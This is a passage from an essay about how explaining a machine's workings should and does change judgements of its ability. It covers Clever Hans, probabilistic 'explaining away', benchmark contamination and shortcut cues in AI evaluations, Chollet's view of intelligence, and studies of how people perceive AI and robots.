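The imagined neuroscientists gave nobody a reason to avoid the surgeon, because they only explained how the surgeon's skill works. Other explanations show that a success never required the skill it seemed to demonstrate. Block's invented chess player Jones, for example, seems to hold his own against two grandmasters but only passes each one's moves to the other. In a real case, the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people watching him.

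### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed able to read, add, identify musical notes and work out the day of the week for a given date, answering mostly by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing him in *Clever Hans*. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% when nobody present did. For sums, Pfungst and the horse's owner each whispered a number in his ear, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums after telling each other their numbers.

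Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. Questioners were giving him the answers without realising it. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when he reached the right number, which stopped him. Pfungst could get any answer he wanted by making these movements on purpose.

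The head movements explain how Hans could give correct answers without doing arithmetic. They don't by themselves prove that he couldn't add, since a child who copies a neighbour's answers may also know the subject. His failure when nobody knew the answer is stronger evidence, because a horse that could add should still have got some of the sums right.

Over a century later, Beran (2012) complained in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* that too many studies of animal cognition were still passing peer review without proper controls for accidental cues.

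### How much a narrow method explains away

In 1972 the psychologist Harold Kelley described how people reason when any of several causes would be enough to produce an event. Once they know that one was present, they no longer need the others to explain it. In probability theory, the equivalent is called explaining away: one possible cause becomes less probable when a rival cause is found to be present. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) gives the example of a wet pavement, which makes both rain and a running sprinkler more likely. If we then see that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely again.

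Suppose 1,000 machines take a test. Ten per cent have general ability, and 20% have a narrow method that works only on this test. Having one doesn't change a machine's chance of having the other. Machines with at least one of the two pass, and the rest fail.

| | Narrow method | No narrow method |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 20 machines | 80 machines |
| No general ability | 180 machines | 720 machines |

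Of the 1,000 machines, the 720 that have neither fail, and the other 280 pass. Of those 280, 100 have general ability, so a pass raises the probability that a machine has general ability from 10% to 100/280, or about 36%.

Suppose we open up a machine that passed and find the narrow method. It must be one of the 200 machines in the first column, of which 20 have general ability, so the probability returns to 10%. It falls no lower, because a machine with the narrow method would have passed with or without general ability, so the discovery only cancels the evidence from the pass. If we find no narrow method, the machine must be one of the 80, and we can be certain that it has general ability.

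The size of the drop depends on what we believed beforehand. Someone who knew that narrow methods were common would lower their estimate from 36% to 10%. Someone who had assumed that only general ability could pass the test would lower it from 100% to 10%. Many people were in the second situation when a machine beat Kasparov, because they thought that chess required general intelligence. A large drop can mean that the earlier estimate was much too high.

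In real cases, four things determine how far the probability should fall: how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many causes there are. Morris and Larrick identified these in 1995, as *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) recounts. If the narrow method in the example worked only half the time, a pass would raise the probability of general ability to 53%, and finding the method would lower it to 18%. The pass would still be some evidence of general ability, because the narrow method might not have worked that time.

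The number of possible causes matters most when we try to rule them out. Suppose a second narrow method were as common as the first and independent of everything else. Passing would then raise the probability of general ability only to 24%, and showing that the machine lacked the first method would raise it to 36%. We can be certain of general ability only after excluding every other way to pass, including ways nobody has thought of.

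### Rival causes and parts

Suppose we learn that the machine "only multiplies numbers", rather than that it uses a narrow method. All 1,000 machines in the example multiply numbers, so 100 of the 280 that passed still have general ability, and the probability should stay at 36%. A description should lower our estimate only if it is more likely to be true of machines without the ability than of machines with it. Remarks that commit the redescription fallacy don't meet this condition.

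The narrow method is a rival explanation for the pass, because a machine with no general ability could have used it to pass the test. The multiplications are part of both explanations, since the machine would use them whether it passed through general ability or the narrow method.

Whether something is a rival cause or a part depends on which ability is in question. A child who has memorised the times tables can say that seven eights are 56. The memorised table is a rival cause of that answer if we want to know whether the child understands multiplication, but it is part of the ability to multiply 347 by 68 on paper. People don't think less of someone's long multiplication when they learn that the person knows their tables.

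Similarly, Deep Blue's search is part of its ability to play chess, so understanding the search is no reason to expect weaker moves. But the search is another explanation for a victory that some people had taken as a sign of general intelligence, so Hofstadter was right to change his mind about what chess requires.

A system with a very large number of narrow methods is harder to judge. If a system has one method for one kind of problem, that method clearly explains its success without general ability. But general ability might itself consist of ten thousand such methods and a good way of choosing among them. McDermott, for instance, suspected that a grandmaster's skill consists largely of comparisons with remembered positions. Inspecting the methods one by one wouldn't show whether the system has general ability. A more useful test would be to give it problems that none of its methods covers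 and see whether it can combine methods or invent a new one.

### When the causes are not independent

The estimate falls back to 10% only if machines with the narrow method are just as likely as others to have general ability. Suppose instead that 80 of the 200 machines with the narrow method have general ability, while the total number with the narrow method and the total number with general ability stay the same. A pass then raises the probability of general ability to 45%, and finding the narrow method lowers it only to 40%. This could happen if the same training produced both. For example, a model that reads more text might memorise more answers and also get better at working out new ones.

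Finding one cause can even make another more likely. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, imagine an island where three kinds of mosquito carry the same fever. Suppose two of them rarely bite but nearly always bite together. A feverish patient who learns that one of these bit them should think it more likely that the other did too. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, had already pointed out this effect.

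The causes can also tend to exclude each other. If only 5 of the 200 machines with the narrow method had general ability, finding the method would lower the probability to 2.5%, well below the original 10%. Such exclusion may be common in systems built to do well at one task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that once developers fix an objective, the process of meeting it tends to take every available shortcut, whether people or an automatic training procedure does the work. If a shortcut is enough to meet the objective, the system has no need to develop a broader ability.

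People don't always overreact to rival causes. Cruz and colleagues note that participants in experiments usually lower their estimate of one cause when they learn of another, but by less than the calculation requires. Their own results suggest this is partly because people sometimes think the causes reinforce each other. But those experiments concern things like mosquito bites, and people may reason differently about machines.

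### Cues in the test data

AI systems can pick up accidental cues too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading vision-language models, which take both images and text, on six visual benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. They gave the models the questions without the images and videos, and didn't mention that anything was missing. On average the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described details of the missing images and reasoned from them.

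That percentage includes lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that normally scores 80% would keep about 31% of its accuracy by picking at random. Even so, the models were clearly getting a lot of information from the questions. When the researchers told a model there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they let it assume there was one. Evaluators often use such guessing to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss many of them.

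Asadi and colleagues also deliberately built a narrow method. They trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. They chose a model released a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training.

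A program that cannot see can therefore get a better score than a radiologist on this test, so a high score is very weak evidence that a model can read X-rays, though it doesn't show that the model can't. To find out, researchers can compare the same model's answers with and without the image, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) does for a set of spatial tasks. Removing the image barely changed the scores on some tasks, so a high score on those is little evidence of vision. On other tasks the scores fell by up to 60 percentage points, which shows that the models were using the images.

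Models often use both the cues and the image. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that the open-source models they tested did use images, but that losing fine visual detail affected their answers less than their accuracy would suggest. Sometimes a model's answer stayed the same even though its internal support for the correct answer had weakened.

The X-ray questions also show how hard it can be to tell a rival cause from a part of the ability. Knowing which lung diseases are common helps a doctor make better diagnoses, so it is part of being good at diagnosis. But it is a rival cause if the test is meant to measure how well someone reads an image. A habit in how the test's writers phrase wrong answers is easier to classify as a rival cause, because it is no use to a doctor with a real patient.

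### Questions seen in training

A model may also do well because its training text contained the test, which is called contamination. Researchers had reported that further training improved the scores of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a public set of 500 maths problems, even when the training rewarded answers at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Qwen might be so strong at maths that almost any extra training would help, or it might already have seen the problems, so that the extra training helped it recall the answers.

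They gave one version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the first 60% of each problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. Llama3.1-8B, a similarly sized Meta model, scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released set of problems, Qwen's results fell to 0% and 2%.

Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems, which couldn't have been in the training text. On these, only rewards for correct answers brought steady improvement. They concluded that contamination, not mathematical strength, explained the earlier gains. This experiment alone would leave some doubt, because arithmetic is a different kind of maths from most of MATH-500. The word-for-word completions are much harder to explain without contamination.

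Qwen could still do some maths. It solved some of the new arithmetic problems, though its accuracy fell as they required more steps. But its MATH-500 score was no longer good evidence of its ability, so an estimate had to rely on tests it couldn't have seen.

Contamination can undermine a score more when the test has faults. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on the test, partly because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all recite the original fixes or other details of some tasks. Some tasks also required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned. A good programmer would be unlikely to guess the name, so a model that used it had probably seen and remembered the fix, and its success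 is almost no evidence of skill.

It would still have been a mistake to conclude that the models couldn't program. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later withdrew this recommendation too, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some of their tests accepted incomplete fixes and others rejected correct ones. The exact pass rates therefore mean little, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

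### Buying skill

Contamination and accidental cues are faults in a test, which better researchers could fix. Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that even a faultless test of skill at a fixed task doesn't measure intelligence, because developers can improve a system's performance by building in their own knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's team did, or by adding training data. Doing either doesn't necessarily make the system any better at handling things it wasn't prepared for.

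He illustrates this with a program that stores a great many situations from a video game, along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the action stored with it. With enough stored situations, it could play any game for which developers can generate unlimited data. It can cope with slightly unfamiliar situations, but how far they can differ from the stored ones depends on the rule for judging similarity, which more data doesn't improve.

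OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is a real example he gives of skill that didn't extend far. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

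Chollet uses this argument to answer people who complain about the AI effect. He quotes one who says that people would consider him very bright if he beat the world chess champion, so it seems unfair not to say the same of a machine. Chollet replies that nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that also help with many other things, whereas a machine may have reached the same level in another way.

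The calculation supports him. If 1% of the candidates in the example had a narrow method, instead of 20%, a pass would raise the probability of general ability to 92% instead of 36%. Narrow methods for chess are much rarer among people than among machines, so it is not a double standard to treat the same victory as strong evidence of general ability in a person and weak evidence of it in a machine.

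Chollet goes further and says that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. This seems too strong, because some skills can't practically be acquired from stored examples alone. His game-playing program needs stored situations close to any it might encounter. Nobody could collect enough of them for open-ended conversation, for the same reason that nobody could build Block's table. A skill is better evidence of general ability the harder it would be to acquire without that ability, and most games are much easier to master without it than open-ended conversation is.

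### Could vast data produce general ability?

The best objection to dismissing a skill because it came from vast amounts of data is that training on such data may produce general ability. If a system trained on enough varied material became able to handle unfamiliar tasks, "it learned that from an enormous amount of data" would explain how it gained general ability, and would no longer be an alternative explanation for the skill. The same training could also leave the system with many memorised answers. Finding some of them would then be only weak evidence against general ability, as in the example where 80 machines had both memorised answers and general ability.

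Chollet accepts that a machine that learns may be intelligent, and that people and animals also rely on a lot of built-in knowledge and experience. In 2019 he thought the evidence showed that neural networks generalised only to situations close to their training data, but he allowed that later methods based on them might generalise further. He insisted that high scores at a game with unlimited data couldn't prove that they did. Researchers would have to test systems on problems that neither the system nor its developers had prepared for, so he designed a set of such puzzles, called ARC.

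Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, taking into account how different the new tasks are from what it already knows. By this definition, a system that has to read a thousand times as much as a person to learn the same skills is less intelligent than the person. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence comes down to efficiency, but accepts efficiency as one sign of it.

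Inefficient training matters to a judgement of capability mainly when the system has to learn something new from few examples. A system that can already do a job doesn't do it worse because its training took a long time.

The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. OpenAI Five spent all 45,000 years of its training on one game and learned only that game. A language model's training text covers an enormous range of subjects, so if the model does well at many tasks that nobody prepared it for, it is less likely to be using a separate narrow method for each. But that range also makes it harder to find a question unlike anything the model has read.

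## Experiments on explaining a machine to people

Several studies bear on how much explanations lower people's opinions of machines. Researchers have compared people who know more and less about AI, shown people videos about language models, and let them watch a robot's decisions on a screen. Some questions were about people's wonder at the machine, some about its ability, and some about whether it has a mind. The results look contradictory if these are lumped together.

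### Knowing more and feeling less awe

The best evidence about awe comes from marketing research. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared people who knew more and less about AI, and in most comparisons those who knew less were keener to use it. They also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all 36 chose people who know a lot about AI.

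In the fifth study, 1,000 people recruited online took a 17-question multiple-choice test about AI and then gave ratings on seven-point scales. They rated statements about magic, such as that AI "seems like wizardry", and about awe, such as getting goosebumps at the thought of the AI behind products and services. They also rated how capable an AI algorithm is of seven tasks: composing a song, recommending a gift, playing the piano, writing a news article, driving a car, piloting a plane and recommending music.

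With each additional correct answer on the test, the magic rating was 0.13 points lower on average and the awe rating 0.14 lower, but the capability rating was 0.07 higher. Someone who got 15 questions right would typically report 0.7 points less awe than someone who got 10 right, and rate AI 0.35 points more capable. These differences are modest, but anyone who used awe as a rough measure of how capable people think AI is would wrongly conclude that people with lower test scores thought it more capable.

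People who knew less about AI also feared more what it might do to humanity and thought it less capable, yet they were slightly keener on AI products. Tully and colleagues attribute this keenness to the sense that AI is magical.

Their fourth study found the same pattern for magic among 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population. This time the test had 25 questions, and magic ratings were 0.09 points lower for each correct answer. The researchers also asked whether people would prefer an AI or a human to do five jobs, such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story, and the preference for AI was 0.10 points weaker for each correct answer. They didn't measure awe or capability in this study.

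Tully and colleagues explain these results with the example of a program that predicts how funny a joke is. Someone who knows little about AI may suppose that the program has a sense of humour, which would be astonishing. Someone who knows about pattern matching can see how it might make the prediction without one. Weizenbaum expected a similar change in ELIZA's admirers, but as a result of having one particular program explained to them.

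If this account is right, knowledge should reduce enthusiasm only for tasks that seem to need something distinctively human. The seventh study tested this prediction with another 1,006 people. One group considered ten of these tasks, such as writing an opinionated editorial, and another considered ten related tasks that seem less human, such as checking facts for a news outlet. Each correct answer on the knowledge test was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points weaker in the first group and 0.08 points stronger in the second.

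People who know more about AI are evidently not just less favourable towards it in general. But the seventh study measured only whether people preferred an AI or a person for the job, so it doesn't show that awe or capability ratings reverse in the same way. The result might also arise because well-informed people think AI is better suited to checking facts than to having opinions.

A bigger difficulty is that these studies measured what people already knew about AI and didn't teach them anything about it. People who score well on such a test differ from others in many ways. In a separate study of 401 people, Tully and colleagues found that high scorers also tended to do better on a test of history, biology, geography and literature, and were more willing to adopt new technology. Long experience with AI might both teach people about it and reduce their awe, without either change causing the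 other. The link between people's knowledge of AI and how often they used it remained after the researchers controlled for general knowledge and similar differences, but they didn't run that check on awe.

Tully and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary anyone's knowledge, and say that raising it meaningfully in a short time is hard. They still warn that demystifying AI may make it less appealing. That would follow only if teaching people about AI makes them respond to it like people who already know about it.

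The higher capability ratings partly reflect knowledge of what AI can do. Programs could already write news articles and recommend music when these people took the test, so a well-informed person had reason to rate AI highly for those tasks. The longer test also included questions about good practice and regulation. A high score therefore doesn't mean that someone has followed any program's workings from start to finish, or that doing so would raise their estimate of it.

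### Language models as machines, tools and companions

Researchers can more easily tell what an explanation does if they decide who receives it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI into four groups. One group watched no video. The other three each watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

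The researchers based the three versions on Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physical causes, by what a thing is for, and by the beliefs and aims we attribute to it. The machine video covered the mechanisms that let a language model produce text, so it comes closest to a decomposition.

Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The companion group averaged 2.76, and the other three groups together averaged 2.40. The machine video had no reliable effect on these ratings. The group without a video averaged 2.44, and the published averages imply about 2.38 for the machine and tool groups combined.

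Some ratings had little room to fall. Emotional capacities averaged 1.75 across all the groups and bodily ones 1.12, barely above the minimum. But cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, averaged 4.60. A mechanistic explanation could have lowered the cognitive ratings if it made people see much less of a mind in language models, but Chen and colleagues report no sign that it did.

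The machine video is also a weaker test than it might seem, because all three videos included the same short account of how language models learn from data. The companion and tool groups therefore heard part of the explanation too, and only the comparison with people who saw no video compares a mechanistic explanation with no explanation. But the companion group shows that people can hear how a system learns and still attribute more of a mind to it, if the rest of the video encourages them to.

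Chen and colleagues asked people how they felt about language models overall, though not whether they felt awe. The machine group felt more warmly about the models than people who saw no video (4.98 compared with 4.48), and was more confident of getting a model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). Both results would be surprising if hearing about the mechanism generally made people think less of language models. Still, someone can like a technology and feel able to use it without finding it wonderful.

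Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the mental capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question they saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious AI system whose output the researchers had prepared with a real language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its responses, including some with correct answers, contained contradictions. For example, one response stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that diving is completely banned in the area.

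People in every group gave the same answer as Theta about three quarters of the time, and the choice of video made no reliable difference. But people who had watched the machine video were more careful about contradictions. They agreed with 87% of the consistent responses and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups.

This effect is useful because a response that contradicts itself deserves less trust whether or not the system has a mind, and the machine group became more selective without thinking less of language models in general. The benefit has limits. The questions were obscure, and participants agreed with Theta at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so noticing contradictions would not have protected them from a consistent wrong answer. Participants also saw far more unreliable responses than they normally would.

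Ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in the first experiment to 5.22 in the second, although language models improved considerably in the nine months between them. Both groups watched the same videos, so the second group had not learned more from them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have been growing more familiar with the technology. They recruited the second sample slightly differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it indicates that opinions of AI may fall even when nobody explains how it works.

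Trying the system may also affect the ratings. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who rated the mental capacities after working with Theta's responses gave lower cognitive ratings than those who rated them beforehand. The responses were often wrong or contradictory, so people who had just spent several minutes reading them had good reason to think less of the system's ability to reason.

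### Telling children what a robot lacks

Some attempts to make machines transparent go beyond explaining how they work and tell people what to conclude. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Van Straten, Peter and colleagues did this with 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot that chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced.

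The robot said the same things to every child, but an experimenter sitting beside the child added remarks at 14 points. A randomly chosen half of the children heard remarks about what robots lack, while the other half heard about unrelated things, such as the dragons and witches in fairy tales. The two scripts were almost exactly the same length. Afterwards, the children answered questions on a five-point scale.

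| | Unrelated remarks | Remarks about what robots lack |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| The robot thinks, chooses and has feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| The robot is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Talking to it felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| I trust the robot | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| I feel close to the robot | 3.89 | 3.75 |

Every difference except the one for closeness was statistically significant. The largest, however, partly measures whether the children had listened to the experimenter, who told them that robots can't think on their own and that Nao "doesn't feel anything". The children then answered a questionnaire on whether Nao could think for itself and be happy or angry.

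Van Straten and colleagues recognised this overlap and used a second measure, with questions such as whether Nao was like a machine or was a kind of person. That score fell too, from 3.53 to 2.22. But the experimenter had also told the children that Nao was a machine, so the second measure only partly solves the problem.

Some of the remarks gave the children better evidence, because they showed particular things the robot could not do. When the conversation with the robot, Nao, turned to fries and pancakes, the experimenter invited the child to answer "pizza" instead. She pointed out that Nao couldn't respond properly because its computer held only sentences about the two expected foods. Later she turned the robot to face the wrong way, and it carried on as if nothing had happened. The study can't separate the effect of these demonstrations from the effect of just being told that robots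 have no thoughts or feelings.

Van Straten and colleagues suspect that addressing thoughts and feelings directly made the difference, because earlier researchers had found little effect from showing children a robot's mechanical side. In one study they describe, children who watched someone program a robot and heard how it worked still credited it with feelings and free will. In another, introducing a robot as a machine rather than as a friend made no difference to what children later said about its mind. The earlier researchers used group discussions or simple either-or questions, so they might have missed a moderate change.

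According to van Straten and colleagues, children can believe both that people build and control a robot and that it has a mind. "Someone programmed it" implies "it has no mind" only with a further premise, which the experimenter in the Dutch study supplied.

During the session, neither group learned how the robot really worked. An assistant was operating it from a distance, and most of the children didn't notice.

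### Watching a robot make decisions

An explanation can also show people that more is going on inside a machine than they expected. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) worked with a cheap tracked robot called R5, which moves around an enclosure looking for people. Its program has six main goals ranked by priority, including avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors and detecting humans. A goal becomes active when the robot's sensors detect the right conditions, and a more urgent goal can interrupt a less urgent one. If the robot detects heat that might come from a person, it moves about and flashes coloured lights to encourage the person to move. The person's movement keeps triggering the heat sensor, which confirms that somebody is there.

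The researchers made a display that shows these goals as a diagram and highlights the active ones while the robot runs. In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the display alongside. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, with the display on during some periods and off during others. Participants in both experiments then described what they thought the robot was doing, and a researcher marked their descriptions out of 6.

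| | Video only | Video with display | Robot only | Robot with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of description (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display clearly helped people understand the robot, even though nobody explained the diagram to them. It didn't prevent every misunderstanding. One participant with a technical degree wondered whether the robot was going to throw something into a bucket.

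Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) had already published the results for the 45 video viewers in *What Does the Robot Think?*, where they called the increase in "thinking" counter-intuitive. They had expected people who understood the robot better to be less inclined to describe it in human terms. They suggest that people assume navigating a room is easy, and so were surprised by how many different behaviours the robot used.

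The result is fragile. It rests on 15 of 23 people answering yes, compared with 8 of 22, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference among the science-centre visitors was smaller and could easily be due to chance. The researchers also matched the video groups by hand instead of assigning people at random. The figures are therefore weak evidence that an explanation makes people see more of a mind, but better evidence that it needn't make them see less.

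If the suggested explanation is right, learning how a machine works can raise or lower people's opinion of it, depending on how much they had assumed it was doing. ELIZA's rules do much less than its conversations suggest, whereas people watching R5 may think it does hardly anything until they see from the diagram that six goals are competing for control.

Participants' ratings of the robot's intelligence barely changed in either experiment. Wortham and colleagues think people may be unsure what "intelligence" means. When asked only whether a robot is intelligent, each participant has to decide whether the question is about the robot's abilities, its inner life or how clever its designers were, so an explanation could change one of these opinions without changing the average rating much.

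*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) also found almost no change in perceived intelligence when an AI assistant added a brief rationale to its output. About three quarters of the people who received the rationale reported seeing it, so the lack of effect wasn't mainly due to people overlooking it. But a rationale gives reasons for one answer without explaining how the assistant produces answers, so adding one is a poor test of what happens when people learn how a machine works.

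### Watching a robot draw

In *From Product to Producer*, Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues (2025) found that people considered robots' drawings more creative after seeing more of how the robots made them. The 60 participants rated still-life drawings on a scale from 0 to 100, in three stages. At first they saw only finished drawings. Next they also watched videos of the lines appearing, filmed from beneath a transparent table to keep the robots out of sight. Finally, they watched the robots draw.

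Average creativity ratings rose from 48.3 to 52.8 and then to 58.5. Whether the robot was a simple pen plotter or a jointed arm made no reliable difference.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the discount, because watching a pen move doesn't explain how the lines were chosen. A human artist had made all the drawings, and the robots were retracing them from a script. The researchers had told participants that the robots worked autonomously and, at the final stage, that each robot was using a camera to observe the arrangement of fruit and toys in the room. They revealed the truth only after the last ratings.

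People therefore gave the robots the most credit for creativity after seeing the most of the performance, though they still knew nothing about where the drawings came from. Like Block's chess player Jones, the robots were passing on somebody else's work. Explaining this to participants would have given them a good reason to credit the artist instead, but the experiment did not measure how far the ratings would then have fallen.

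Pennanen and colleagues mention earlier research in which people valued artworks more highly if they believed the works had taken more time and effort. Watching a robot work on a drawing might have a similar effect. Practice or growing comfort with the task could also account for some of the increase in ratings, because everyone went through the stages in the same order. The researchers chose a fixed order because people who had already seen the robots could not then judge a drawing as if they hadn't.

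In an exploratory analysis, Pennanen and colleagues also found that people who used AI more tended to give lower creativity ratings, while people with more experience of robotics gave higher ones. How much people knew about AI technology made no reliable difference. These findings need confirming, but they don't suggest that technical familiarity always makes people harder to impress.

### The missing experiment

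No one seems to have published an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the participants get a step-by-step explanation of a particular feat and everyone then rates how impressive it is. Tully and colleagues measured awe but didn't explain anything. Chen and colleagues assigned explanations at random, but they explained language models in general and didn't measure awe. Experiments that change only whether a work is labeled "AI" or "human" don't include an explanation.

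The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show all participants the ELIZA conversation about the boyfriend, then teach one group the keyword rules and the queue and give another group an equally long history of the program. After checking that the first group understood the rules, they could ask everyone separately how much wonder they felt, whether the program understood the user, and how it would reply to new sentences. They could then repeat the experiment with a chess program, teaching minimax and asking people to predict the program's results against players of various strengths.

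Those predictions would be the most informative part, because researchers could compare them with what the programs do. Someone who learns ELIZA's rules would be right to expect less of it in an unfamiliar conversation. But if learning minimax leads someone to expect a grandmaster-level program to start losing to club players, they have let their loss of wonder affect their judgement of what the program can do.

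Without such an experiment, the evidence for the discount is indirect even for awe, where it is strongest. In two large samples, people who knew more about AI found it less magical, and in one of them they also felt less awe. People may still enjoy the explanation itself. At the science centre, 12 of the 27 people who saw R5's decisions on the screen said they felt happy and 10 said they felt excited. Of the 28 who saw only the robot, 5 said they felt happy and 5 said they felt excited. The overall difference in reported emotions fell just short of statistical significance.

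None of these studies shows that learning how a machine works makes people underestimate what it can do. People who knew more about AI rated it more capable, and people who watched the machine video felt more confident about using language models and relied less on contradictory answers. But most of the researchers asked about general impressions. Agreement with Theta is the closest any of them came to testing whether an explanation helps people judge when a machine will be right. The explanation improved their judgement only when an answer contained a contradiction they could notice.

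People's beliefs about machine minds changed most when they heard claims about whether machines have minds. They attributed more of a mind to language models after a video presented the models as companions, and less of one to robots after an experimenter said that robots can't think or feel. Explaining only how a machine works had little effect, apart from the fragile increase in attributed "thinking" in R5. Many people may stop seeing a mind in a program only if they learn its procedures and already believe that procedures can't understand.

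## When the lowered opinion is a bias

People may be right to think less of a machine after its workings are explained, as Clever Hans's admirers were right to think less of the horse. A critic who calls the lowered opinion a bias has to show that the explanation didn't justify it. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call a pattern of reasoning biased when it lacks adequate justification. This definition is sensible but hard to use in an experiment, because people disagree about which justifications are adequate.

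Three signs would suggest that a lowered opinion is a bias. People might discount a machine's feat but not the same feat by a person whose workings they know in equal detail. Their opinion might depend on whether they heard about the success or the explanation first. Or they might change the standard to exclude a machine that has already met it.

These three signs matter only for judgements that can be wrong, such as an estimate of what a machine can do. Someone who learns how a conjuring trick works before the show will feel less wonder than someone who learns it afterwards, but neither has made a mistake. An opinion that shows none of the signs can also be incorrect. For example, someone who believes that nothing made of simple parts can think applies the same standard to people and machines, but may be wrong about both.

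### The same work with a different label

Researchers can test for a double standard by keeping the work the same and changing only who they say made it. *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023) reports four experiments that did this, in which about 2,000 participants rated creativity on five-point scales. In the first, students in Hong Kong saw six paintings in an Australian Aboriginal style. The researchers told half the students that AI had made three of them and Aboriginal artists the other three, and told the other half the reverse. The later experiments, with American participants recruited online, used supermarket posters, ideas for new businesses, and the paintings again.

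| | Labelled as AI's work | Labelled as a person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings (students) | 3.43 | 3.65 |
| Supermarket posters | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| Business ideas | 3.45 | 3.43 |
| Paintings (online participants) | 3.84 | 4.27 |

Only the differences for paintings were statistically significant. A general prejudice against AI's work should have lowered the ratings of the posters and business ideas too.

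Even with the paintings, the label may have given people a legitimate reason to give lower ratings. The students' creativity score included authenticity, and a program's imitation of Aboriginal art is not authentic in the way an Aboriginal artist's painting is. The online participants' score included novelty, and the researchers had told them that AI could paint in this style after seeing a number of the artists' paintings. Someone who believed this could reasonably consider the AI's paintings less novel.

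The experiment with business ideas came closest to describing a person and a machine in equal detail. Participants read that either a text-processing AI or an aspiring entrepreneur had come up with the ideas after seeing countless other startup ideas. In fact, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had written all of them. When the AI and the entrepreneur were said to have learned in the same way, people rated the ideas almost identically.

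Participants thought that AI had put less effort into the posters and business ideas than a person would have, and those who perceived less effort tended to give lower creativity ratings. Magni and colleagues conclude that perceived effort partly explains why people rate AI's work lower. But when they varied how long each painting had supposedly taken, more time raised the average rating only from 4.01 to 4.11. People still preferred a quick painting by a person to a slow one by AI.

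None of the participants learned how an AI system makes a picture, so the experiments test for prejudice against machines as authors. People could have that prejudice even if learning how a system works didn't make it seem less impressive to them.

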